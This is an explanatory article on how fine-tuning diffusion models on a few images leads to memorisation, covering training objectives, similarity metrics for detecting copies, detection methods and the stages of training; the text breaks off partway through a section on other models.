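# Memorisation in fine-tuned diffusion models: how training length trades exact recall against general ability

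## How diffusion models are fine-tuned, and what memorisation means

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images, video or other data by removing noise, step by step, from a random starting pattern. Developers train such models on very large collections of captioned pictures. Other people then fine-tune them by continuing the training on a small set of their own, so that the model learns a face, a product, a drawing style or a single clip. Training on so little material can leave a model able to reproduce the training pictures almost exactly, which researchers call memorisation. The longer a model trains on a few items, the less able it tends to be to generate anything else.

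In *From Gist to Verbatim*, Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues (2026) tested the extreme case of fine-tuning on a single photograph. They trained Stable Diffusion 2.1, an openly released text-to-image model, on one portrait from FFHQ, a public collection of face photographs. Training ran for 5,000 update steps, each averaging over eight noisy versions of the portrait. At intervals they generated images from new seeds, where a seed is the random noise from which the model produces an image. At first the seeds gave unrelated pictures. By the end, in the examples they show, every seed gave the portrait, with the same expression, lighting and background. They repeated the procedure separately for each of 80 photographs of people, animals, vehicles and plants. Training left the model's own weights unchanged and adjusted only 8,192 extra numbers that enter the network alongside the caption. That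 is one number for every 216 colour values in a picture of 768 by 768 pixels, and the rest of the portrait came from what the model had learned about photographs in its original training.

Some people want a model to reproduce its training data. *Compression as Adaptation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to compress video. It fine-tunes a model on one 81-frame clip and stores the result as a vector of 131,072 numbers at roughly one to three bits each, or between 16 and 49 kilobytes in total. Anyone with the vector and the same base model (the pretrained model before fine-tuning) can regenerate the clip, though with some loss of detail. Personalisation needs something slightly different, since a dog's owner wants pictures of that dog in new scenes, not copies of the old snapshot. Memorisation also threatens the people in the training photographs and the artists whose pictures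 were used. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) names privacy leakage and copyright infringement as the main risks. For example, if a family shares a model fine-tuned on its own portraits, anyone who receives the model may be able to regenerate them.

### Noise, denoising and the training loss

The usual recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a training image x_0 and mix it with random Gaussian noise ε:

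x_t = α_t x_0 + σ_t ε

Here t is the noise level, α_t is the share of the image that remains and σ_t is the strength of the noise, with α_t² + σ_t² = 1. Ho and colleagues used 1,000 levels. The image is almost intact at the first level, and almost none of it remains by the last, where α_t is about 0.006.

One training step draws an image, a noise level and a noise pattern, mixes them by the formula, and gives the network the mixture x_t together with t. The network, written ε_θ, has to predict the noise that went in. The loss is the squared error, averaged over all the random draws:

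L(θ) = E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

To generate a picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and works down through the noise levels, subtracting a scaled portion of the predicted noise at each step. The original version also adds a little fresh noise at every step except the last.

Many different images could have led to the same noisy mixture x_t, and the network cannot determine which one did. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that, because the error is squared, the best possible prediction is the average of ε over all the cases compatible with x_t. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean image, because once x_t and ε are known, the formula gives x_0.

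Most current models work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent. A separate network, the autoencoder, turns the image into a smaller array before training and turns the generated array back into pixels. The video model CogVideoX-2b, for instance, represents 49 frames of 480 by 720 pixels with about 1.1 million numbers, some 45 times fewer than the colour values in the clip. This compression limits how exactly a model can recall an image. When Guo and colleagues fitted a model to a single photograph, the quality of the reconstruction levelled off, which they attribute to detail lost in compression.

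Captions enter by another route. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 a text encoder turns the caption into a series of vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and layers known as cross-attention let every region of the image draw on those vectors during denoising. Sampling usually strengthens the caption's effect with classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the caption c and one with an empty caption ∅, and the sampler combines them:

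ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, ∅) + w [ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)]

With w = 0 the caption has no effect, and with w = 1 the result is the ordinary captioned prediction. Above 1, as *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) explains, the sampler moves towards the caption and away from what the model would have generated without it. *On the Design Fundamentals of Diffusion Models* (2023) describes how one network can predict both with and without a caption: developers drop the caption from a random share of the training examples. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the method, builds on an earlier kind of guidance that raised image-quality scores but reduced diversity. Its weight of zero corresponds to w = 1 here, so a guidance scale is hard to interpret without its formula. Since guidance can narrow the range of outputs, any report of copying should state the setting. Saglietti and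 colleagues sampled at w = 3, using the learned numbers in place of a caption. Guo and colleagues switched guidance off and still recovered their images.

Many newer models, including the image model Qwen-Image and the video model Wan, use flow matching instead. Flow matching mixes the image x with noise ε along a straight line, x_t = (1 − t)x + tε, where t runs from 0 for the image to 1 for pure noise. The network predicts the velocity along that line, ε − x. Guo and colleagues show that a model trained this way can be converted into a diffusion model and back.

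### Why copying is the optimum

Flow matching makes it easy to see what the loss favours. Suppose the training set consists of a single image x. The network receives x_t and t, and because x never changes there is nothing to average over: the noise must have been ε = (x_t − (1 − t)x)/t. Subtracting x gives the velocity that brings the loss to zero:

v(x_t, t) = (x_t − x)/t

A sampler that starts from noise x_1 and follows this velocity moves along the line x_t = x + t(x_1 − x). At t = 0 the second term is zero, so every seed ends at the same picture, x. This behaviour minimises the loss, so what Saglietti and colleagues saw at the end of training was not a malfunction.

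With n training images the calculation is only a little longer. Gu and colleagues derive the exact optimum, which amounts to estimating the clean image as a weighted average of the training images:

x̂(x_t) = Σ_i w_i x_i, with w_i proportional to exp(−‖x_t − α_t x_i‖² / 2σ_t²)

The weights sum to 1, and the weight is largest for the training image closest to the current mixture. The ratio between weights grows as the noise falls. If one image is closer than another by 2 units of squared distance, its weight is 2.7 times as large at σ_t = 1, about 55 times as large at σ_t = 0.5, and nearly nine million times as large at σ_t = 0.25. The estimate is therefore a blur of many training images early in sampling and a single training image late in sampling. A model at the exact optimum can return only its n training images.

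A diffusion model can therefore generate new images only if training misses this optimum. On large collections, it misses by a wide margin. Gu and colleagues trained a standard model on the 50,000 small CIFAR-10 images and found no copies among 10,000 outputs. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) attribute such results to training that settles on a smoother solution long before it reaches the minimum. Fine-tuning on one or a few images gives far less protection against copying, and captions can reduce it further. For a given caption, the average in the formula includes only the training images with that caption, so an image with a unique caption is in the same position as the single image x, however large the rest of the collection.

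### What each method changes

Fine-tuning normally keeps the loss of the base model. What varies is the training data and the set of numbers that training may adjust.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight of the denoising network. The autoencoder normally stays frozen, and the text encoder often does too. The resulting checkpoint, or saved set of weights, is as large as the base model.

DreamBooth, which Ruiz and colleagues published in 2023, is a version of this for a single subject. The user supplies a few photographs and captions them with a rare word followed by an ordinary one, such as "dog". After training, prompts containing the rare word produce images of that particular dog. Guo and colleagues note that the method updates a large portion of the model and that each new subject needs its own large set of weights. Because the rare word makes the caption unique to those few photographs,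 by the argument above they are the optimum for any prompt that repeats it.

A LoRA adapter (the letters stand for low-rank adaptation) leaves the base model's weights as they are and adds a small correction to some of them. If W0 is a frozen weight matrix with m rows and n columns, the adapted layer uses

W = W0 + AB

where A has m rows and r columns, and B has r rows and n columns. Only A and B train. The number r is the rank, and it sets how much the correction can express. Take an attention layer in CogVideoX-2b that maps 1,920 numbers to 1,920 numbers. Its full matrix has 3,686,400 weights. An adapter of rank 16 has 16 × (1,920 + 1,920) = 61,440, or 1.7 per cent of that, and an adapter of rank 1 has 3,840. Across all the layers of a large model the total is still substantial, which is why Guo and colleagues go further and generate all the adapter's entries from one shared vector.

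Even an adapter this small can store a photograph. Guo and colleagues trained adapters on one photograph with Qwen-Image, a model of 20 billion parameters, for 1,000 steps at batch size 64. Rank 1 gave a reasonable reconstruction, and higher ranks improved it. Saglietti and colleagues also tried rank 1, on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with one model-generated image, without adapting the cross-attention layers that process the caption. The outputs still converged on the training image, so copying does not require changes to those layers.

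Learned embeddings change the least. Training adjusts only a few vectors, which act as the caption does, and leaves the whole network frozen. In textual inversion, the best-known method of this kind, the new vector takes the place of a word in the prompt. Saglietti and colleagues instead passed their vectors through a second cross-attention pathway, parallel to the one for text and using the same frozen weights. They trained eight vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or 8,192 numbers in total. Setting these vectors to zero restores the model's original behaviour exactly, as does detaching a LoRA adapter. Full fine-tuning and DreamBooth overwrite the original weights, so undoing them requires a saved copy of the base model.

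### Memorisation, reconstruction, regurgitation, extraction

People use "memorised" loosely, for anything from a copied photograph to a familiar style. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) draws on machine-learning research to give lawyers stricter definitions. Under these definitions, a model has memorised a training item if someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that specific item. Reconstruction means getting the copy out by any method, including methods that bypass ordinary generation. Regurgitation means that the model generates the copy as an output, whatever the user intended. Extraction is regurgitation in which the user was deliberately trying to get the copy.

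Suppose a model is fine-tuned on six portraits of one woman. If she asks for a picture of herself on a beach and gets back one of the portraits, that is regurgitation. If a stranger downloads the model and tries captions until a portrait appears, that is extraction. A portrait could also be recovered without running the sampler to the end, which would be reconstruction. Under flow matching, the network's first prediction already implies a finished picture, x_1 − v(x_1, 1), and for a model at the one-image optimum this picture is the training image itself.

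Memorisation happens during training, before anyone types a prompt, so Cooper and Grimmelmann call it a back-end phenomenon. They call regurgitation and extraction front-end phenomena. The distinction matters in practice because researchers mostly measure memorisation by attempting extraction, and a failed attempt shows only that one set of prompts and seeds did not work.

Two of their examples show what counts as memorisation. Researchers at Google DeepMind gave Stable Diffusion the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a grainier, slightly shifted copy of a photograph of her from the training set. This is extraction, which proves memorisation. The other example is an image from OpenAI's DALL·E 3 of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognisable, but no such picture existed to copy, so under these definitions the image is not memorisation. The legal distinctions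 may be different. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that a model which has memorised a work is a "copy" of it under US copyright law, while *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues, as its title indicates, for treating memorisation and copyright as separate questions.

Learned embeddings complicate the definitions of memorisation because they can themselves carry information about the target. Saglietti and colleagues used them to make a frozen model reproduce QR codes with random content. These codes cannot have been in the base model's training data, so the information that singled them out must have come from the 8,192 trained numbers. Cooper and Grimmelmann discuss a joke by the economist Tyler Cowen that a toothpick contains today's *New York Times*, given a sufficiently elaborate way of measuring it. A two- or three-word name that brings back a whole photograph avoids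 this problem because it holds almost no information about the picture, whereas thousands of numbers optimised against the target may supply that information themselves. Memorisation in a fine-tuned model is therefore a property of the base model together with its adapter or embedding, and recovering an image by training new vectors does not show that the base model had already memorised it.

Cooper and Grimmelmann deliberately leave open how close a copy must be to count as near-exact. Images, text and music require different tests, and their argument depends only on applying the same test throughout.

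## How to tell a copy from a resemblance

To decide whether an output is a near-exact copy, an evaluator has to choose a similarity measure and a threshold, and changing either can reverse the result. It is sensible to start with pixel comparisons, which take little compute, then use networks that tolerate small changes, and finally inspect the closest pairs by eye.

### Pixel distance and the distance ratio

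Pixel distance takes two pictures a and b of the same size, with colour values between 0 and 1, and averages the squared differences over all d values:

ℓ(a, b) = √( Σ_i (a_i − b_i)² / d )

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, measured a distance of 0.031 between the photograph of Ann Graham Lotz and Stable Diffusion's copy of it. The model also generates a recognisable picture of Barack Obama, but they do not count it as memorised because the four nearest training images are all more than 0.3 away.

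A low pixel distance is good evidence of copying when the pictures have a lot of detail. Plain pictures cause false matches. Carlini and colleagues found that many outputs looked close only because they shared a grey background, so they cut each image into 16 tiles and used the largest distance between corresponding tiles. One differing tile is then enough to reject a match. In practice, missed copies are more common than false matches. If the model shifts, mirrors or recolours a training photograph, the pixel distance rises sharply, although anyone would call the result a copy.

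A fixed threshold also treats an empty sky and a crowded street alike. The distance ratio corrects for this by asking how much closer the nearest training image is than the next one:

r = d_1 / d_2

The ratio r is the distance from an output to its nearest training image divided by the distance to its second-nearest. Verma, Dileep and colleagues (2026), in *Early Signatures of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, count the output as a copy when r is below 1/3. For example, an output at distances 0.05 and 0.20 has a ratio of 0.25 and counts as a copy, while one at 0.15 and 0.20 has a ratio of 0.75 and does not. The cut-off may matter little for comparing training runs. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (2026) repeated its analysis at 1/6 and 1/12 and found the same trends. The choice of second neighbour mattered more. With a training set of cars and deer,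 the second-nearest image to a car was sometimes a deer, so the analysis took both neighbours from the same class.

The ratio test is even less reliable on small fine-tuning sets. With one training image, there is no second neighbour, so the ratio can't be computed. With a burst of nearly identical portraits, a good copy might lie at 0.03 from one and 0.04 from the next, so the ratio is 0.75 and the test misses the copy. With five unrelated pictures, d_2 is always large, so a loose resemblance can pass as a copy. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a ratio test on pixels, then a second test on network features, and then inspection by hand. The inspection was needed because some pairs that passed both tests showed different objects of the same kind against similar backgrounds.

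### SSCD, DINO, LPIPS and DreamSim

SSCD (self-supervised copy detection) is a network that turns an image into a vector. It is trained to give nearly the same vector to an image and to altered versions of it. The SSCD score of two images is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so identical images score 1.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, compared ten such networks on ten datasets. They built five of the datasets themselves, by pasting pieces of one image into another or by having a diffusion model paint new surroundings around a fragment. SSCD did best overall on these five. On pasted objects or backgrounds that they had also blurred, flipped or recoloured, SSCD's retrieval score was 67 out of 100, against 46 for DINO and 20 for CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. A different network did best on the five ordinary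 retrieval datasets, where a match could be another photograph of the same building. A copy test has to recognise the same picture, which is a separate task from recognising the same subject.

Researchers use at least three SSCD thresholds:

- **0.7** is the usual standard for a close copy. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses it to label memorised prompts, and Wu, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, call it strict success.
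- **0.6** is Wu and colleagues' looser standard. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, use it as their only one.
- **0.5** picks up partial copies too. *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) treats scores above it as a sign of memorisation but warns of false positives.

A copying rate is therefore hard to interpret without its threshold, and the scores don't always have an obvious gap where a threshold could go. For one generated image in *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026), the five best candidates scored between 0.24 and 0.39 on SSCD, with the top three within 0.05 of each other.

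DINO is a general-purpose vision network trained without labels. The DINO score is again a cosine, and it compares what two pictures contain. *Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026), a study of video models that reproduce a given subject, notes that such scores can stay high when the pixels differ. Two photographs of one dog on one sofa may score high whether or not either is a copy. This makes DINO useful for checking that a personalised model has learned the dog. The goal is roughly a high DINO score with a low SSCD score, which suggests that the model has learned the dog without copying its training photographs.

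LPIPS is a distance, so lower means more alike. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Emotion Editing* (2026) explains that it compares the features of two images position by position in several layers of a network, then adds up the differences using learned weights. It therefore captures layout better than a single vector does, but the cut-off for calling an image a copy depends on the pictures. *Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Thermodynamic Singularity* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) required a distance of at most 0.03 for images of 32 by 32 pixels, where low resolution makes false matches easy, and at most 0.1 for faces of 256 by 256.

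DreamSim is trained on human judgements of which synthetic images look alike. *CLPIPS* (2026) reports that DreamSim outperforms LPIPS in some settings where content matters, though no current measure closely matches human judgements. DreamSim has the same drawback as DINO for detecting copying, because people judge many images to be similar when neither is a copy of the other. It can rank candidates for a person to inspect, but a DreamSim score alone is weak evidence of copying.

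### From single pairs to a whole training set

Wu and colleagues use two summary figures for a fine-tuned model. Let X_0 be the training set with n images x_1 to x_n, let Y be the set of outputs under test, and let s be the SSCD score. Average similarity takes the best match for each training image and averages:

AS = (1/n) Σ_i max_{y in Y} s(x_i, y)

The average extraction success rate is the share of training images whose best match exceeds a threshold τ:

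A-ESR_τ = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ max_{y in Y} s(x_i, y) > τ ]

The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Take an invented model fine-tuned on five photographs:

| Training photograph | Best SSCD score | Recovered at 0.7? | Recovered at 0.6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.82 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.69 | no | yes |
| C | 0.66 | no | yes |
| D | 0.63 | no | yes |
| E | 0.35 | no | no |

The scores add up to 3.15, so the average similarity is 0.63. At a threshold of 0.7, the success rate is one in five, and the owner might call the leak an isolated case. At 0.6, the same outputs give a success rate of four in five. The average doesn't show whether there is a strict copy either, since five photographs that all scored 0.63 would have the same average, but none would count as a copy at 0.7. Success rates for real models can be just as sensitive to the threshold. In Wu and colleagues' tests on LoRA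 adapters trained on single objects, their best method recovered 4 per cent of the images at 0.7 and 18 per cent at 0.6. It is safer to publish the best score for each training image, which takes only one line for a handful of images, and to show the pairs that fall between the two thresholds.

Both figures start from the training images, but estimating how often users will see a copy requires starting from the outputs. *FPAN* (2025) takes each output's best score against the training set and reports the 95th percentile, because an average over thousands of harmless outputs can hide a few copies. The percentile can also miss copies. If 30 outputs in 1,000 are copies, all of them lie above the 95th percentile and may not affect it, so the number of outputs that score over the threshold should be reported too.

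### One lucky match, or the same picture every time

A training image counts towards the success rate if just one output passes the threshold, so the rate tends to rise with the number of outputs. Suppose a model has copied nothing, but one output in 500 passes by chance. If the outputs are independent, an evaluator who tries 500 seeds has a 63 per cent chance of at least one match and about a one in ten million chance of ten or more.

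Carlini and colleagues used agreement between a model's outputs as evidence of memorisation. They generated 500 images for each caption, linked every pair that looked nearly identical, and predicted a memorised image wherever at least ten outputs were all linked to one another. Searching for these groups gave fewer false alarms than searching for single pairs. The method also works without the training images, since it compares the outputs only with each other.

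When the target is known, it helps to separate how far the outputs are from it and how much they differ among themselves. Saglietti and colleagues represent each output as a vector z_i, with mean z̄ over the seeds, and the training image as z*. They then compute

bias² = ‖z̄ − z*‖² / ‖z*‖²

and a variance, which measures the spread of the z_i around z̄ on the same scale. If both are near zero, every seed returns the training image. Low variance with high bias means that the model has collapsed onto some other picture. Saglietti and colleagues compute the figures twice, once with DINOv2 features for content and once in the autoencoder's latent space for surface detail. Only the second can confirm exact recall, because the content figure drops while poses and backgrounds still vary.

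Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence of copying when several training images share a caption, as in DreamBooth. One seed may return the first photograph and another the fourth. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated 20 images per prompt from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and found prompts whose outputs matched as many as 17 different training images. Outputs for such a prompt vary widely even if every one is a copy. The remedy is to match each output to its nearest training image, then count how many seeds match each one.

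### Two controls

The first control is to run the same prompts, seeds and guidance setting on the base model. Kim and colleagues did the equivalent with a face model trained on CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Before fine-tuning, none of its outputs came within an LPIPS distance of 0.1 of a training image, and 0.08 per cent came within 0.3. After 50,000 steps of fine-tuning, mostly on the same 100 portraits, the figures rose to 28.5 and 33.1 per cent. Hardly any of these matches can be chance resemblance or copying left over from the original training.

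A personalised model is hard to compare fairly with its base model, which has not learned the rare word and so will draw any dog. Almost any fine-tuned model will seem to copy its training images by comparison. Giving the base model a written description of the dog is fairer, and using a second fine-tuned model that learned the subject without heavy repetition is better still. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, planted 50 images, each repeated 50 times, in the training data of a LoRA adapter. They compared this adapter with both the base model and an adapter trained without the planted repeats.

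The second control compares the outputs with similar images that were never in training. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) splits its dataset before training and compares 4,000 outputs with both halves. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) uses the same kind of comparison to check the memorisation measures. If a supposed memorisation score responds just as strongly to unseen images, it is measuring something else, such as image quality or low diversity.

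Anyone fine-tuning on six portraits can hold back a seventh for comparison. If the outputs have a similarity score of 0.55 against the six and 0.52 against the seventh, the model has learned the face. Scores of 0.85 and 0.52 suggest copying. The seventh should not come from the same burst of shots as any of the six, or a copy of one portrait will match it too.

Comparing a whole set of outputs with a set of real images does not show whether a model is copying. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of the two sets, so a model that only copies can still have a good FID. Marion and Wu trained models on small parts of CIFAR-10 until the models copied, and found that FID was almost the same against training and test images throughout.

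### Copies of part of a picture

A fine-tuned model may put a copied figure in front of a new background, or keep a copied background and change the figure. Somepalli and colleagues count either as replication if an object appears identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as a crop or a flip. They explain why a single similarity score per image handles such partial copies badly. If an output combines a car from one training photograph with a tree from another, a distance between whole images can place the output very close to both photographs only if it also places the photographs close to each other, although they have nothing in common. They therefore split each image's features into chunks and keep the best-matching chunk. This finds partial copies, but it also responds more to shared content.

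Whole-image scores are also a poor measure of how much of a picture has been reused. When *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025) varied the reused share, SSCD scores scattered widely at intermediate shares.

Di and colleagues' method, FB-Mem, uses a segmentation network to divide the output and the training image into foreground and background. It first compares the full images. If their similarity is below the threshold, it compares the foregrounds and then the backgrounds. It labels the output a verbatim copy, a foreground copy, a background copy or no copy. All comparisons use MS-SSIM, which measures agreement in brightness, contrast and structure at several scales.

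In a test on 1,500 hand-labelled outputs, SSCD separated full copies from non-copies almost perfectly. It was worse than MS-SSIM at telling full copies from partial ones, with 83 per cent accuracy against 91 per cent, because a small differing region could lower its score. MS-SSIM was also faster, taking 24 seconds to compare one output with 500 training images, while SSCD took over five minutes. But MS-SSIM compares pictures position by position, so it can miss a copied figure that has moved across the frame.

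The model's purpose determines whether a match in the foreground or the background matters more. A model personalised on photographs of a dog should reproduce the dog, so a foreground match is a concern only if the pose, lighting and outline come from one particular photograph. A copied living room behind the dog may be the more serious leak.

### Video: content and motion

A video model can copy a clip's movement with or without copying its images. *Frame by Familiar Frame* (Rahman, Perera and Patel, 2024) introduced VSSCD, the first video version of SSCD. It joins the SSCD vectors of all frames in a clip into one long vector, then compares two clips by the cosine similarity of their vectors. On UCF-101, a collection of clips of human actions, mirrored copies scored 0.97, rotated copies 0.86 and unrelated clips 0.08.

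Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, object that a single copied frame can expose a person, and that VSSCD's averaging hides such a frame. Their version, GSSCD, takes the highest SSCD score between any frame of the generated clip and any frame of the training clip. They had people label 1,000 videos from the model ModelScope. GSSCD reached an F1 score of 0.92 and VSSCD 0.81, where 1 means no false alarms or missed copies. Chen and colleagues count a clip as copied if its score is above 0.4, a lower threshold than for still images. When a model animates a supplied picture, that frame should be left out of the comparison, because if it comes from the training clip, GSSCD will be high whatever the model generates.

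For motion, Chen and colleagues first compute the optical flow, an arrow at each pixel that shows where it moves between one frame and the next. S(i, j) is the average cosine between the arrows at step i of the generated clip and step j of the training clip. The motion score is the best average over k consecutive steps:

OFS-k = max_{i,j} (1/k) Σ_{n=0}^{k−1} S(i+n, j+n)

In tests, k = 3 worked best, and the threshold is set at 0.5. A filter first removes still frames and camera pans, in which all the arrows point the same way. Without this filter, the measure flags ordinary pans as copies, and its AUC falls from 0.97 to 0.76. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores above a randomly chosen non-copy, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The content and motion scores can differ widely. For VideoCrafter2, 4 per cent of outputs counted as copied content and 23 per cent as copied motion.

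Rahman and colleagues tested motion indirectly by giving a model the first frame of a training clip and then altered versions of that frame. Quality fell when they mirrored the frame, which they took as a sign that the model had learned particular sequences rather than movement in general. Chen and colleagues reply that quality may fall for other reasons, and that the test doesn't produce a score for individual clips. The test is still useful for a model fine-tuned on a single clip, since mirroring the first frame takes seconds.

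### Detection without the training images

Someone who downloads an adapter usually has no training images to compare its outputs with. Several methods instead look for signs of memorisation in the model's predictions.

The best-known one uses the quantity that classifier-free guidance multiplies:

m_t = ‖ε_θ(x_t, c) − ε_θ(x_t, ∅)‖

One sign of memorisation is how much the caption changes the predicted noise. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* found this change unusually large for memorised prompts, because the caption pulls every seed towards the same picture. The signal is strong at the first denoising step, so a service could stop generation before the copy appears. Chen and colleagues adapted the measure to video by taking the largest value over the frames, and for motion they used the change from each frame to the next. Using one step gave an AUC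 of 0.89 for content and 0.81 for motion, while using all 50 steps gave 0.98 and 0.93.

The method predicts whether a given caption will make the model reproduce a training image. *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) points out that this is different from measuring how well the model has memorised the image. The method will miss a memorised photograph if nobody tests the caption that reproduces it.

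Other methods examine the shape of the model's learned distribution. Around a memorised image, probability forms a narrow peak, so small changes in any direction make the picture much less likely. Sharpness measures estimate how steeply the probability falls. Local intrinsic dimension counts the directions in which a picture can vary and remain plausible, and Yu and colleagues cite work that links memorisation to values near zero. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, prove that measures of size such as m_t work mainly at medium and high noise, where probability falls about equally in all directions. At low noise they add a measure of direction, the angle between the model's prediction without a caption and the change the caption makes to it.

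Verma and colleagues use the peaks to find copies that ordinary sampling misses. They take an output, add some noise, remove it with the model, and repeat. Near a memorised image, this process keeps returning to that image. At one stage in the training of a small face model, 0.1 per cent of ordinary outputs were copies, and 500 such cycles raised the share above 30 per cent. Ordinary sampling alone therefore cannot show that a model has not memorised images. Settling on one picture does not prove copying either, because early in training many runs settled on pictures that matched no single training image.

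The thermodynamic method of Kim and colleagues, from October 2026, starts from what happens when a single training image x' spreads out under added noise. At time t the flow at a point x has velocity (x − x') / 2t, which grows without limit as t approaches zero. A model that reverses this flow exactly must therefore produce very large velocities in its last denoising steps. The method averages their squared size over N outputs:

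Φ = −(β/2) (1/N) Σ_i ‖v̂_t(x_{t,i})‖², with v̂_t(x) = x − ε_θ(x, t)/σ_t

Here β is the rate at which noise enters. The name comes from physics, where the same expression gives the rate at which a diffusing system loses free energy, divided by its temperature. If Φ stays moderate to the end, the model has not memorised. It may have memorised if Φ becomes hugely negative, but that does not prove it.

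### How well detection works on fine-tuned models

Unusually, Kim and colleagues tested fine-tuned models. They fine-tuned one model trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CelebA-HQ, each for 50,000 steps on subsets of different sizes. With 100 images, 99.8 per cent of the CIFAR-10 model's outputs and 57.7 per cent of the CelebA-HQ model's counted as copies by LPIPS. With 1,000 images, the figures were 3.7 per cent and zero. Φ near the end of sampling followed the same order, including when they mixed other images into the training at intervals.

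This is encouraging for comparing checkpoints of one model, but it does not give a cut-off for judging a single unknown model. The smallest subset was also about twenty times the size of a typical DreamBooth set.

Most available error rates are for pretrained models. Kim and colleagues compared three methods at the last denoising step on two versions of Stable Diffusion. The second figure in each cell is the percentage of memorised prompts detected when 1 per cent of ordinary prompts are wrongly flagged.

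| Method | Version 1.4: AUC, share caught | Version 2: AUC, share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the caption's effect | 0.972, 91% | 0.996, 97% |
| Sharpness | 0.970, 87% | 0.897, 0.1% |
| Thermodynamic, per output | 0.982, 91% | 0.988, 93% |

The order changes between versions, and sharpness nearly fails on the second. The labels are also approximate, because they record whether a prompt is known to cause copying, not whether each output was a copy. Most other detectors have had similar tests. *Broken Memories* (2026), for example, uses 500 known prompts and pretrained versions of Stable Diffusion. Di and colleagues explain that no collections of memorised prompts exist for newer models. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) goes further than most by controlling the false-alarm rate, but does so on a small model without captions and offers no guarantee for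 outputs between clear copies and clear non-copies.

The caption-based method is likely to be less reliable on a fine-tuned model. A rare DreamBooth word is meant to change the prediction strongly, so m_t may be large without any copying. The method can also miss real copying, which is a worse error. For a model trained on one image, the optimal prediction points to that image whatever the caption. If training sometimes dropped the caption, the predictions with and without it become the same, and m_t falls towards zero as every seed begins to return the photograph. Comparing outputs across seeds still works in that case, and anyone who has the training images can compare the outputs with them directly.

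## What a model learns first, and when it begins to copy exactly

A model fine-tuned on one picture learns what the picture shows long before it can reproduce it. Saglietti and colleagues call the early part of training the abstraction regime, when the outputs share the training image's content but still vary from seed to seed. In the later part, the locking phase, every seed converges on the training image. When training updates the whole network on a few images, the outputs can also fill with noise before the model copies exactly.

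### Content within a hundred steps, surface detail much later

The main experiments used 30 pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, 10 each of animals, vehicles and faces. The base model can already produce such pictures, so they should be easier to recall than photographs from elsewhere. Saglietti and colleagues trained eight vectors on each picture without a caption, using the same frozen network and 5,000 steps as for the FFHQ portrait. At about 20 checkpoints, they generated 20 images from fixed seeds and computed the content and surface-detail versions of the bias.

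Content bias collapsed within about 100 steps. Surface bias stayed high over the same period and fell roughly ten times later. The gap was measured using each curve's half-decay step, the step at which the bias has completed half of its total fall. If a bias falls from 1 to 0.2, for example, its half-decay step is where it passes 0.6. The half-decay step for surface detail came a median of 21.4 times later than the one for content. The true gap may be wider, because surface bias was often still falling at step 5,000 and a longer run would make its half-decay step later.

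Content came before surface in all 16 pairings of four content measures with four surface measures, so the order does not seem to depend on how they measured it. Content also came first when they repeated the training for five of the faces from new starting values, although the ratio then varied by a factor of about 1.3.

For a face, the early outputs show other people in a similar style. Later outputs show the right person, but with different poses, clothes and lighting. In the three examples illustrated by Saglietti and colleagues, every seed produced the training image by step 2,500. A DINO score would have levelled off long before then, so a model can still be getting closer to a copy after its DINO curve goes flat.

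Training on real photographs went through the same two stages with less time between them, and the median ratio across the 80 photographs was 10.6. Saglietti and colleagues suggest that the base model can represent less of a photograph's content on its own, so the vectors have to supply more of it.

They also trained 1, 8, 32 or 64 vectors for each picture. Extra vectors lowered the final surface error but had almost no effect on how soon the content appeared. A single vector learned the content on the same schedule but had not finished locking after 5,000 steps. Too little capacity can therefore prevent an exact copy, but it does not explain the abstraction regime, which occurred even with 64 vectors.

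### The same order in other models

Saglietti and colleagues repeated the experiment with a LoRA adapter, a newer image model and a video model. The adapter was the rank-1 version that did not modify the text layers, and its outputs went through abstraction before they locked. The image model was a four-billion-parameter version of FLUX.2, which uses flow matching. With eight trained vectors per picture, it reproduced a person's identity and pose much earlier than the exact appearance of the training image.

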